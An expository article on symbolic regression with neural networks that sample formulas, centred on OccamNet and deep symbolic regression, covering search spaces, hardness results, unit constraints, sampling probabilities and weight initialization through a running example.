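# Symbolic regression with neural networks that sample formulas, and what explicit formulas offer for transparency

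## What symbolic regression is and what a sampling network adds

Regression fits a function to measured inputs and outputs. The function can then predict the output for a new input. In ordinary regression, a person first chooses the function's form, such as a straight line, and a computer adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form and the numbers together and produces a written formula.

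*Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2023) illustrates the difference with the force F between two electric charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r. A linear model, F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, is easy to read, since a negative θ₃ means that the force falls as the distance grows, but physics gives good reason to think it is wrong. A neural network would predict the force well, but it passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and nobody can see from the weights how distance affects the prediction. A model whose internal calculation people cannot follow is called a black-box model. When symbolic regression succeeds, it returns Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², together with the value of k.

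The designer of a neural network normally sets its layers and connections before training starts, and training changes only the weights. Symbolic regression, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes it, treats both the structure and the constants as unknowns. Given data points (xᵢ, yᵢ), the task is to find an expression f and constants θ that make a loss such as Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))² small, usually with some preference for short expressions. Ordinary regression searches only over θ. Searching over f as well takes much more computation, because the number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their depth, as *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) notes.

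### A running example

The formula y = (x² + x)/(x + 2) will serve as the example throughout. It is a test function from *OccamNet* (Dugan, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a neural network of the same name for symbolic regression.

A search's primitives are the basic operations it can use to build formulas. For this function, Dugan and colleagues supplied two copies each of multiplication, addition and division, along with the constant 1 and values of x between −6 and 6.

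An expression tree shows how the parts of a formula combine. This one has a division at the top. Its left branch leads to the addition of the product x·x and x, and its right branch leads to the addition of x and 2. Variables and constants are always at the tips of the tree, and operations are at the branching points. A computer evaluates the formula from the tips upwards.

Expression size is the number of operations, variables and constants in the formula. The tree has four operations and five tips, so its size is nine. If squaring were a primitive too, the same function would have size eight, which is one reason to be careful when comparing sizes across programs. Another is that researchers use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while calculating them in different ways, as Aldeia (2025) complains in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*.

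A computational graph is a diagram without loops that shows which operation feeds which. A tree is the special case in which every result feeds only one later operation. In a graph, several operations can share a result. Sharing helps here because 1 is the only constant available, so the search has to build the 2. Let s = x + 1. Then x² + x = x·s and x + 2 = s + 1, so y = x·s/(s + 1), which takes four operations. A tree with the same inputs would need five because it would have to calculate x + 1 twice.

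Each tree specifies one formula, but one formula can have many trees. Long division gives another version of the example:

x² + x = (x + 2)(x − 1) + 2, and therefore y = x − 1 + 2/(x + 2).

This version also has size nine, but it shows different features of the curve. When x is far from zero, the last term is tiny and the curve runs close to the straight line x − 1. As x approaches −2, the same term grows without limit. Dugan and colleagues had suspected that their network, OccamNet, might get stuck on the nearby line and never find the full formula, but it found the correct function in nine of ten trials. (They print the line as x + 1, but the division gives x − 1.)

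### Fit and recovery

Fit is how close a formula's predictions are to the data. Recovery means finding a formula mathematically equivalent to the one that generated the data. In general, a formula can fit well without achieving recovery. Suppose that all the measurements in the running example lay between x = 50 and x = 100. The line x − 1 would then be off by less than 0.1%, a fit that most people would accept. But at x = 0 the true value is 0, and the line gives −1.

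A formula can fit the data closely and still be badly wrong outside their range. In *Vitrify Exact Learning*, Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026) gave seven symbolic regression programs 1,101 noise-free points of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, for x between 0.2 and 2. Six of the seven resulting formulas matched the data to within 3.4%, but all seven were off by 27% to 167% when extended past the data by half the width of that range. The Fresnel integral has no finite expression in sines, exponentials and logarithms, so programs limited to such functions could only approximate it. The example also favours the rival method that the paper presents. On 53 classic test formulas, the best of the other programs they ran recovered 33.

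They count a function as recovered when it agrees with the target to about one part in 100,000, both inside the range of the data and for half a range-width beyond it. The test compares values, not written expressions, so a correct form with slightly imprecise constants passes, and an approximation that works only where there were data fails. It requires the true function for comparison, which someone with real measurements usually doesn't have.

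### From genetic programming to networks that sample

Computer programs searched for laws in data well before neural networks were used for the task. Makke and Chawla recount that BACON, which Patrick Langley developed in the late 1970s, used rules of thumb to rediscover versions of Coulomb's law and of Galileo's law for the pendulum. Genetic programming later became the dominant method. Koza, its best-known advocate, listed symbolic regression among its uses in a 1990 Stanford technical report. Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas and scores each one's fitness, which is how closely it matches the data. The better formulas survive, and the program makes new ones from them by swapping branches between two formula trees or altering a branch at random. Early versions also drew the constants at random, so a search could find the right structure and still discard it because a constant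 was 2.7 instead of 2.

Symbolic regression reached a wider public with Eureqa, a program from Cornell University. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) described the work behind it in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They used motion tracking to record oscillators on an air track and swinging pendulums, then searched for equations relating the measured variables. For each device the search returned about ten equations of different sizes, and they chose one by hand. For the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the equation they chose was the exact law of energy conservation. That search took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the algorithm had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics".

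Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, dispute that. The fitness score in question compares the ratio dx/dy measured in the data with the ratio that a candidate law f implies. For systems with more than two variables, the published recipe obtains the implied ratio by dividing

∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy) by ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

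Multiplying the second expression by dx/dy gives the first, so their quotient is dx/dy for any f, and every candidate gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer conclude that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different score. They argue that the scores that could have produced the reported laws have Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built in. Their algebra is correct, but their account of what Schmidt and Lipson ran is a reconstruction, and *Science* rejected their comment. In other symbolic regression systems too, the choice of fitness score partly determines what the search can find.

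Unlike genetic programming, which stores formulas, the newer methods use a sampler, a network that holds a probability distribution over formulas and draws candidates from it. *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, to write formulas symbol by symbol. OccamNet, which followed in 2020, instead samples the connections of a computational graph. Both are trained in much the same way. They draw a batch of formulas, score each one on the data, and adjust the network's weights to make the best formulas in the batch more probable.

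Petersen and colleagues describe the idea as "use a large model to search the space of small models". The large model is a neural network that generates formulas, and the small models are the formulas themselves. Once the search is over, the chosen formula makes the predictions alone, so the user can delete the network and read only the formula. It therefore hardly matters that neural networks are hard to read, even though the purpose of the field is to produce readable results. Why the search ended on one formula rather than another remains as obscure as the workings of any large network, but people can test the formula without knowing that.

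A distribution also lets the search use formulas that are only partly right. In one run that Dugan and colleagues report, the probability of the correct formula rose more than a hundredfold before the network first drew it. The network had been drawing similar, partly right formulas, and each time training made those more probable, it also raised the probability of the pieces they shared with the correct one. Genetic programming also passes on good pieces, but only as branches of particular formulas in its population.

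Aldeia judges that deep learning methods still generally do worse than the best genetic programming methods, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* likewise calls the best genetic programming methods highly competitive. Scientists now use both approaches side by side. For example, *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses PyOperon, a genetic programming system, and DSO, the successor to deep symbolic regression. DSO has a hybrid mode that includes genetic programming.

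### Three aims and their tests

People want formulas for different reasons, and a formula that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another.

Someone trying to discover a law wants recovery, but a close fit is weak evidence of it, as the Fresnel integral shows. They therefore have to test the formula on data from conditions that the search didn't cover. Makke and Chawla illustrate this with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses fitted the best astronomical measurements of his day. Newton's laws fitted them as well, and also gave predictions for situations nobody had yet measured.

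Others only want a prediction rule that people can read. Aldeia cites a formula, derived from electronic health records, that predicts which patients have treatment-resistant hypertension. There is probably no exact law of this condition to recover, so the sensible tests are the formula's size and its error on patients whom the search did not use, perhaps along with a doctor's opinion of whether it makes sense. Size and error are also the sensible tests for the 15 real-world datasets on which Dugan and colleagues tried OccamNet, many of them apparently from social science, where they expected noise and no known symbolic law. Aldeia's benchmark separates the two purposes, with one track for prediction and another for data with a known or expected law.

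The remaining aim is to explain a neural network that has already been trained. In a procedure known as symbolic distillation, researchers feed the network inputs, record its outputs, and fit a formula to them. They judge the formula by its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the network, including the network's mistakes. The running example shows how this aim can differ from discovering the true law. An ordinary network trained on data from y = (x² + x)/(x + 2) will give some finite answer at x = −2, because its units are continuous functions, but the true formula has no value there. Although the formula states the law exactly, it describes the network wrongly near x = −2 and would mislead anyone who used it to predict the network's behaviour there.

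For a sampling network, the work from raw data to a formula in use goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the primitives and set limits on how large a formula may grow.
2. Build the sampler, for instance as a layered network whose samples are computational graphs.
3. Train it and fit the constants in the formulas it draws.
4. Weigh it against the alternatives, including samplers that write one symbol at a time, and settle on a method.
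5. Pick one formula from the candidates and test whether it is the right one.
6. Compare its predictions with those of a black-box model.
7. Read it, and work out what its terms do and do not reveal.
8. Check its bounds and limits, with a proof where one is possible.
9. Where the goal is to open up a trained network, put formulas in place of some of its parts.

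## Choosing the operations and limits of the search

Before training starts, the user determines which formulas the search can reach, mainly by choosing which primitives to include, which fixed constants to supply, how large a formula may grow, and which combinations to forbid. The user also decides whether formulas may contain free constants, whose values the program fits to the data.

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) defines the search space as all functions that can be built by composing primitives. If the primitives are +, −, ×, two variables and the constants 1 and −1, the search can produce only polynomials with integer coefficients. It cannot produce 0.5x₁, however long the formula, unless the user adds division or a free constant.

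Depth limits exclude formulas in a similar way. In the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), building x + 2 from x and 1 takes two additions, the second using the result of the first, and the division has to come after both. The formula therefore needs three layers of operations, and a search limited to two cannot produce it.

Free constants mainly slow the search, because the program has to fit them in every formula it tries. Petersen and colleagues allow at most three per formula in deep symbolic regression. On problems with free constants, they also halve the number of formulas tried, from two million to one million.

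### How fast the number of formulas grows

Suppose a formula has n operators, each with two inputs and chosen from four kinds, such as +, −, × and ÷. Its tree then has n + 1 leaves. If each leaf holds one of four variables or constants, there are C(n)·4ⁿ·4ⁿ⁺¹ possible trees, where the Catalan number C(n) = (2n)!/(n!(n + 1)!) is the number of possible tree shapes.

| Operators | Tree shapes | Trees |
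|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 81,920 |
| 4 | 14 | 3,670,016 |
| 5 | 42 | 176,160,768 |
| 10 | 16,796 | about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 14 | 2,674,440 | about 7.7 × 10²³ |

A computer that tested a million formulas a second would need more than 2,300 years to test all the formulas in the ten-operator row. A formula with fourteen operators has 29 symbols, including its tips, which is still within the 30-symbol limit of deep symbolic regression.

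Allowing longer formulas enlarges the search more than allowing more kinds of operator. Doubling the kinds of operator from four to eight multiplies the number of formulas with five operators by 32, but allowing a sixth operator multiplies the count by about 50. A user who is unsure whether a primitive belongs in the set can often include it and offset the larger search by slightly lowering the size limit.

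Many of these trees are duplicates. With one operator and the tips x, y, 1 and 2, there are 64 trees but only 37 different functions because, for example, x + y equals y + x and x·1 equals x. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a formula's size depends on its form. With squaring as a primitive, x⁴ + x³ takes five operators, while the equivalent x²(x² + x) takes four, or three as a graph that shares x². A search therefore needs to reach only the smallest version of a formula, which may lie in a far smaller space than the textbook version.

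### What the hardness proof establishes

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time bounded by some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Virgolin and Pissis prove that symbolic regression is NP-hard by showing that it contains a known hard problem, the unbounded subset sum, which is to decide whether numbers from a given set of whole numbers, each used as often as one likes, can add up to a target. They express this problem as a dataset with a single row, where the inputs are the numbers and the output is the target. The only primitive is +, so every formula is a sum of inputs. With inputs 6, 10 and 15, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has zero error if the output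 is 31, but no formula has zero error if the output is 29. Anyone who could always find the best formula quickly could therefore solve every unbounded subset-sum problem quickly. The problem remains NP-hard when formulas can include free constants, because a second row in which every input and the output are zero forces the added constant to be zero.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the earlier hardness proof covers only sums and leaves out formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). The objection doesn't undermine the result, because the user's choice of primitives is part of the problem, and a method that handled every choice would have to handle the case where addition is the only operation. Their own proof represents all formulas as trees inside one large graph and translates symbolic regression into a known hard problem about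 finding trees in graphs. But proving hardness requires the reverse, a way to turn every instance of the tree problem into symbolic regression.

The theorem implies less in practice than its name suggests. It concerns the worst-case difficulty of finding a formula guaranteed to fit the training data best, with no penalty on size. It does not establish how hard the problem is for typical scientific data, or how hard it is to find a formula that is merely very good. Subset sum itself is easy when the target number is not too large, because a computer can list every possible total up to that number.

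Users do lose the guarantee of finding the best formula. Virgolin and Pissis note that existing programs either search without this guarantee or find the best formula within a heavily restricted space. A sampler belongs to the first group, so the space may contain a good formula even when the sampler fails to find one. Small spaces are also more tractable than one might expect from the theorem. Kahlmeyer and colleagues sample small graphs at random and try every assignment of operators to each. Combined with a step that simplifies larger problems by adding new variables, this method recovered more known formulas than the leading methods they tested.

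### Ruling out formulas in advance

Petersen and colleagues apply four general rules in deep symbolic regression:

- A formula must have between 4 and 30 symbols.
- The inputs of an operator may not all be constants, because the result would only be another constant.
- A function may not act directly on its inverse, as in log(exp(x)).
- No trigonometric function may appear anywhere inside another, as in sin(x + cos(x)).

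The second and third rules remove only redundant formulas, but the others remove real candidates. The minimum length excludes x·y, which has three symbols. The ban on nested trigonometry excludes the formula for a frequency-modulated radio signal that carries a pure tone, although Petersen and colleagues defend the ban by saying that such formulas appear in virtually no scientific domain. It would also exclude sin(exp(x₀)·sin(x₁)), whose graph Dugan and colleagues use to illustrate OccamNet. The ban could make it impossible for someone studying oscillations to recover the correct formula.

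Deep symbolic regression enforces its rules while it samples a formula, one symbol at a time. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of every forbidden symbol to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The alternative is to finish the formula, check it, and discard it if it breaks a rule.

A program can enforce a rule by discarding finished formulas that break it or by setting the probability of forbidden symbols to zero during sampling. Both methods permit the same formulas but draw them in different proportions. Suppose the rule forbids exp directly after log, and a sampler starts half its formulas with log and half with sin. After log it writes exp 80% of the time and x 20% of the time, and after sin it always writes x. The first method discards the 40% of draws that begin log(exp, and five-sixths of the remaining formulas are sin(x). The second method discards nothing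 and draws log(x) and sin(x) equally often. Compared with discarding, zeroing gives more probability to formulas whose openings would often have led the sampler to break a rule.

Genetic programming usually checks each new formula after mutating or recombining its parents, and undoes the change if the result breaks a rule. Petersen and colleagues tried this with their own rules on 12 standard test functions, and average recovery fell from 60.1% to 32.3%. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, since every rejected change leaves an old formula in the population. However, removing the constraints from their own program and changing nothing else caused no catastrophic drop, so the comparison doesn't show that deep symbolic regression works because of zeroing.

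### Units of measurement

When the data come from physics, units can rule out far more. Nobody can add metres to seconds, and the input of a sine or an exponential must be a pure number. Suppose the formula must give a distance from a speed v, a time t and an acceleration a. There are 36 formulas that apply one operator from +, −, × and ÷ to two of these variables (a variable may appear twice). Only v·t and t·v are in metres.

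*Physical Symbolic Optimization* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) describes a sampler called Φ-SO that builds only formulas with consistent units. If the answer is in metres and the first symbol is +, both branches must be in metres. If the first symbol is × and the left branch is a velocity v, the right branch must be in seconds. The program can work out the required units while the formula is still incomplete, so it never has to finish an invalid one. On a benchmark of physics formulas, Φ-SO outperformed all the other methods once the noise exceeded 0.1%.

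Other programs use units at different points. *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (2024) describes some systems that begin with a dimensional analysis of the data, and others that add a penalty to the error of any formula with inconsistent units. OccamNet has an optional penalty of this kind. In *DISCOVER* (2026), the user lists units, permitted operators and size limits in a configuration file, and the program excludes invalid formulas early in the search. Users can also check the units of a finished formula themselves, whichever program produced it.

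*Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023), a longer account of Φ-SO, reports that giving the network the units of each symbol and the units the next symbol must have typically improves recovery, even when the search does not enforce these units.

Free constants can weaken the restriction, because a constant with suitable units can fix almost any mismatch. For example, v + t is invalid, but v + c·t is valid if c may have units of acceleration. The user therefore has to declare which units the constants may have. Units also can't distinguish at² from ½at², because the two differ only by a pure number. They don't help at all when every variable is a pure number, as in the next example.

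### When the needed function is missing

A search can sometimes build a missing operation from the ones it has. Petersen and colleagues tested whether their program could recover √x without using roots, powers or constants. The program can write √x as exp(½·log(x)), making the ½ from x/(x + x), and it succeeded in 96% of runs. It succeeded in 50% of runs for the cube root of x, which needs x/(x + x + x), and in 3% for the cube root of x². All three functions were in the search space, but the program found those that needed longer expressions less often.

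For other functions there is no detour. Engineers use the Colebrook equation to calculate friction in pipes:

1/√λ = −2·log₁₀(2.51/(Re·√λ) + (ε/D)/3.71).

Here λ is the friction factor, Re is the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow, and ε/D is the roughness of the pipe relative to its diameter. The unknown λ is on both sides. As *Accurate and efficient explicit approximations of the Colebrook flow friction equation* (2018) explains, no combination of elementary functions isolates it, but the Lambert W function does. W(z) is the number w for which w·eʷ = z. With A = Re·(ε/D)/8.09 and x = A + ln(Re/2.18), the exact solution is

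1/√λ = 0.8686·(W(eˣ) − A).

Praks and Brkić (2018), in *Symbolic regression based genetic approximations of the Colebrook equation for flow friction*, searched for a direct formula for λ with Eureqa, without W among the primitives. They wanted one that was quick to compute, with few logarithms, but all the accurate candidates contained many logarithmic terms. A formula without logarithms was off by up to 16.56%. They then gave the search the logarithms of the inputs, a = log₁₀(Re) and b = −log₁₀(ε/D), and it returned formulas such as

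1/√λ ≈ b + 0.904a + 1.08·sin(0.937a − b) − 1.85,

which gives friction factors that are wrong by up to 60%. A longer formula with two sine terms reduced the largest error to 2%. Nothing in the Colebrook equation oscillates. The search used sines because part of a sine wave happened to have a convenient bend.

Results improved greatly once the same researchers supplied the missing function by hand. In *Review of new flow friction equations*, Praks and Brkić (2020) rewrote the problem so that the only unknown part was W(eˣ) − x, a smooth curve in one variable. Eureqa then found the approximation −ln(x) + ln(x)/(x − 0.5564·ln(x) + 1.207), which keeps the error in λ below 0.0023%. They wanted an approximation because it is faster to compute. In the mathematics software they used, the exact function took over three hours on a test of eight million points, while the approximation took 0.42 seconds.

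A user who doesn't know the answer has to infer from the results that a primitive is missing. On data with little noise, the error keeps shrinking as formulas grow, without the sudden drop to almost zero that usually occurs when a search finds the true form. Repeated runs may return formulas with different structures but similar errors. The formulas may also contain terms that make no sense for the subject, like the sines above, or fail just outside the range of the data. A poor search can produce the same symptoms, so adding a plausible primitive and running the search again is a better test. Petersen and colleagues did this for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which has no exact formula in elementary functions. After they added the logarithm and free constants, their program returned a close variant of an approximation that Euler published in 1755. The program's formula gives about 1.0001 at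 n = 1, where the exact value is 1, and gets more accurate as n grows.

Benchmarks mostly spare methods this difficulty. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) point out in *MorphingNet* that SRBench, a widely used benchmark suite, supplies every method with the operators that its known formulas require. Petersen and colleagues likewise choose a set of primitives for each test problem. In the running example, OccamNet's primitives were exactly the operations in the answer, so its nine successes in ten trials show how well it searches a space that contains the formula and little that is irrelevant. Comparisons between methods can still be fair if all get the same help, but the recovery rates are likely too optimistic for someone with new measurements, who has to guess the primitives.

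Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that OccamNet needs its primitives in advance, and they leave choosing them automatically to future work. Gao and colleagues train their network without choosing primitives. Its units can change continuously from, say, an exponential into a damped wave, and a list of familiar functions is used only after training, to shorten the formula. The list still matters for recovery. Their program recovered 96 of 104 formulas in a test where the list included every function needed.

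## Building a layered network whose samples are formulas

OccamNet uses the primitives the user has chosen as the units of a small layered network. Dugan and colleagues adapted the idea from formula networks, whose units are also functions such as sin and ×, so that a user can write out the trained network as a formula. In a formula network, each unit receives weighted sums of the values in the previous layer, and the formula is hard to read unless training pushes most of the weights to zero. OccamNet instead gives each input of a unit exactly one earlier value, chosen at random.

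### From layers to a graph

Each layer consists of primitives and argument nodes. An argument node supplies one input to one primitive, so an addition has two argument nodes and a sine has one. Every argument node has a list of possible sources, with a weight for each. To draw a formula, the program takes these steps:

1. It converts the weights at each argument node into probabilities.
2. It draws one source for each argument node, independently of all the others.
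3. It draws a source for the output in the same way.
4. It traces the connections back from the output and discards every operation that the output does not depend on.

The result is a computational graph and therefore a formula.

In the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), the inputs are x and 1, and each layer holds two multiplications, two additions and two divisions. With s = x + 1, the formula is x·s/(s + 1), and the network can build it in three layers:

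- In layer 1, an addition takes x and 1 and produces s.
- In layer 2, a multiplication takes x and s, and an addition takes s and 1.
- In layer 3, a division takes the results of layer 2, and the output takes the result of the division.

(Dugan and colleagues list a depth of two for this function. Their drawing of a depth-two network also contains formulas with three nested operations, so they seem to leave one layer out of the count.)

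The operations in layer 2 take x and 1 directly from the inputs through skip connections, which bypass a layer. These connections let the same network also return x + 1, or x alone. Without them, every formula would have to use all the layers, and the network could carry x past layer 1 only through an operation that leaves it unchanged, such as x·1.

Different layers can contain different primitives. In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science*, Balla, Huang and colleagues (2022) suggest putting only additions in the last layer when the user expects a sum of separate terms. They also fitted data on US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 with three layers that contained only multiplication, multiplication by a free constant and raising to a constant power. OccamNet returned Y = K^0.249·L^0.754 for output Y, capital K and labour L. The economists Cobb and Douglas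 proposed this form for the same data in 1928, but the result is weak evidence for their theory because Balla and colleagues had limited the primitives to those the form requires.

The conversion from weights to probabilities uses the softmax function with a temperature T. If an argument node has weights w₁, …, wₖ, the probability of source i is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ/T) / (exp(w₁/T) + … + exp(wₖ/T)).

With weights of 0 and 1, the probabilities are 27% and 73% at T = 1, 12% and 88% at T = 0.5, and almost equal at T = 10. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the source with the highest weight approaches 100% (Costa, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020, *Fast Neural Models for Symbolic Regression at Scale*, an earlier version of the OccamNet paper).

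The user fixes the temperatures before training and often sets a higher one at the output, so that the network keeps sampling different final operations while training improves the earlier layers. The exact value does not seem to matter much. When Dugan and colleagues varied the output temperature from 0.5 to 3 on two test functions, all ten runs succeeded at every setting. Training on sin(3x + 2) took between 300 and 450 steps.

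At any temperature, each argument node takes its input from one source. Dugan and colleagues also tried skipping the random draw and feeding each argument node a mixture of all its sources, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting formulas had more terms, and training often converged to a poor fit.

### A network small enough to list

Suppose the inputs are x and 1, and a single layer holds one addition and one multiplication. Each of the four argument nodes takes x or 1, and the output takes x, 1, the sum or the product. If all weights are equal, each argument node takes x half the time, and the output takes each of its four sources a quarter of the time.

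The program can make the draws in 2⁴ × 4 = 64 ways, but these produce only ten different graphs after it discards the unused operations. For example, if the output takes x, the other draws do not affect the graph.

The probability of a graph is the product of the probabilities of its edges, which are the connections that remain. The graph in which the output takes x has one edge and a probability of 1/4. The graph for x·x has three edges, so its probability is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding up the graphs that represent the same function gives the third column below:

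| Function | Graphs | Probability with equal weights | Probability with equally likely graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, x·1, 1·x | 6/16 | 3/10 |
| 1 | 1, 1·1 | 5/16 | 2/10 |
| x + 1 | x + 1, 1 + x | 2/16 | 2/10 |
| 2x | x + x | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| x² | x·x | 1/16 | 1/10 |

Equal weights therefore favour simple functions. More than two-thirds of draws produce x or 1, while one in sixteen produces x². Simple functions are drawn more often because their graphs have fewer edges and because longer formulas can simplify to them, as x·1 does to x.

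The imbalance is far greater in the network for the running example. An argument node has 2 possible sources in layer 1, 8 in layer 2 and 14 in layer 3, and the output has 20. The graph for x·s/(s + 1) has nine edges, so with equal weights its probability is

(1/2)² × (1/8)⁴ × (1/14)² × 1/20,

or about 1 in 64 million. There are 128 versions of this graph, because each of its four operations has two copies and three of them can take their inputs in either order. Even so, only about one draw in 500,000 produces any of them. The output takes x directly in one draw out of 20.

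### Counting a shared part twice

In training, OccamNet uses an approximation of this probability, which it calculates layer by layer from the inputs forward. Each input starts with the value 1. The value of an argument node is the value of its source times the probability of the edge between them, and the value of an operation is the product of the values of its argument nodes.

This is exact for a tree but too low when operations share a result. In the running example, the addition that produces s has the value 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both operations in layer 2 use s, so both of their values include that 1/4, and the division multiplies them together. The approximation therefore counts the two edges behind s twice and gives a quarter of the true probability. In general, if a graph uses a result with value p in k places, the approximation is pᵏ⁻¹ times the true probability.

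The network could also calculate x + 1 separately in each of its two layer-1 additions. That graph has two more edges, each with probability 1/2, so the program draws it a quarter as often as the graph that shares s. The approximation gives both graphs the same probability.

Dugan and colleagues report that the error does not substantially affect training. It does have side effects, one of which concerns the starting weights.

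### Choosing the starting weights

At first, Dugan and colleagues started training with all weights equal, but the network sometimes failed to find complex formulas that fitted well. Training makes a formula more probable only after the network has sampled it or a similar one, and the network sampled complex formulas too rarely.

They therefore developed a procedure that makes all graphs equally likely according to the approximation. It works forward from the inputs and sets the edge probabilities at each argument node so that every graph leading to that node has the same probability.

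In the small network, the argument nodes in the layer already satisfy this, since each takes x or 1 half the time. Each particular sum or product then has a probability of 1/4 before the output draws its source, while the inputs x and 1 have a probability of 1. To compensate, the output has to take the addition four times as often as it takes x. Let a be the probability that the output takes x, and b the probability that it takes the addition. The input 1 and the multiplication have the same probabilities, a and b. Then

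2a + 2b = 1 and a = b/4,

which gives a = 1/10 and b = 4/10. All ten graphs now have a probability of 1/10. The program gets these probabilities by giving the inputs a weight of 0 and the two operations a weight of T·ln 4.

The last column of the table shows that the functions are still not equally likely, because x has three graphs and x² has one. Making them equally likely would require identifying which graphs are equivalent, which the procedure does not do.

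Dugan and colleagues found that full equalization also overcorrects, making the search concentrate on primitives with two inputs because far more formulas contain them. They added a setting E that divides all the calculated weights. E = 1 leaves the weights as they are, and larger values bring them closer together. By convention, E = 0 means all weights start equal.

For the running example's network, the procedure gives these probabilities for the source of the output:

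| Source of the output | Equal weights (E = 0) | Partial (E = 5) | Full (E = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.000002% |
| An operation in layer 1 | 30% | 4% | 0.00002% |
| An operation in layer 2 | 30% | 11% | 0.004% |
| An operation in layer 3 | 30% | 84% | 99.996% |

With full equalization, the program would almost never test a formula that stops before layer 3.

The reason is that larger graphs outnumber smaller ones. The procedure in effect counts about 100 million graphs in this network, and all but about 4,000 end in layer 3. Full equalization modestly raises the chance of drawing the graph for the formula x·s/(s + 1), from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 195,000.

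The approximation adds to the overcorrection because it understates the probability of graphs with shared parts. When the approximate probabilities are equal, those graphs have higher true probabilities than the rest. Dugan and colleagues found that E = 1 and E = 5 worked best overall, but they used equal weights for the running example.

### Finding the most probable formula

After training, OccamNet returns the graph with the highest approximate probability. Taking the most probable source at each argument node doesn't always find that graph. Suppose the output in the small network takes the addition with probability 0.4 and x with probability 0.3, and the addition's argument nodes are still evenly split between x and 1. The addition is the most probable source, but each particular sum has a probability of only 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, while the graph for x has a probability of 0.3.

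Dugan and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which handles each subproblem once and reuses the answer. The algorithm works forward through the layers and records the most probable graph leading to each node. At an argument node, it multiplies the best probability of each source by the probability of the edge from that source and keeps the largest product. At the output of the small network, it compares 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for x with 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 for the addition, and keeps x.

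This search takes about as much computation as drawing one formula. It works because the approximation treats each use of a shared part as separate, so the best graph leading to a node doesn't depend on what else uses that node, although it would under the true probability. A sampler that writes formulas symbol by symbol has no equivalent shortcut, since the probabilities for each symbol depend on all the symbols before it.

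In the experiments that started from equal weights, including the running example, Dugan and colleagues took the source with the highest weight at each argument node. The two methods give the same formula once training has made one source nearly certain at every node the formula uses.

Both methods choose a graph rather than a function. If the ten graphs in the small network are almost equally likely but x·x is slightly ahead, the program returns x², even though the graphs that compute x are together nearly three times as probable as those that compute x².

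### How the network grows

Let N be the number of primitives in each layer, M the number of argument nodes in each layer, L the number of layers and u the number of inputs, including constants. An argument node in layer 1 needs u weights, one in layer 2 needs u + N, and so on. With one output, the total is

M·[u + (u + N) + … + (u + (L − 1)N)] + (u + LN).

For large L, the number of weights grows in proportion to NML², which Dugan and colleagues write as O(NML²), so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples it. The running example's network has N = 6, M = 12, L = 3 and u = 2, so it needs only 12 × (2 + 8 + 14) + 20 = 308 weights.

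This count assumes that all layers are the same size, and such a network cannot represent every formula of depth L. The last operation may take two different additions as inputs, so the layer before it must hold two copies of addition. Those two may take four different additions as inputs, and so on. To represent every formula of depth ten, a ten-layer network would need 2⁹ = 512 copies of each two-input primitive in its first layer.

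Dugan and colleagues suggest adding layers instead of copies of each primitive. Skip connections can carry a result past any number of layers, so a network with k layers can build any formula with k operations by using one operation from each layer. One copy of each primitive per layer is then enough, and the number of weights grows with the square of k.

Extra layers can still make the search harder. With six layers instead of three, training on sin(3x + 2) took 3,100 steps instead of 390, and two of the ten runs failed. On a function equal to x² for positive x and −x otherwise, no runs failed with six layers, and training time rose only from 100 steps to 180. Dugan and colleagues explain that deeper networks can represent more approximations to the correct formula, and that training can get stuck on one of them.

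### What independent draws allow and prevent

Because the draws are independent, the program can make them all at once and then evaluate the complete formula in a single pass through the network. All the formulas in a batch also have the same layer layout, so a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of them together. By contrast, the recurrent network in *Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression* (2026) must draw each symbol before it can calculate the probabilities for the next.

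OccamNet loses some of this speed because it evaluates every operation in every layer, including those it later discards. Dugan and colleagues estimate that it did more than eight times the necessary calculations in their tests with eight primitives.

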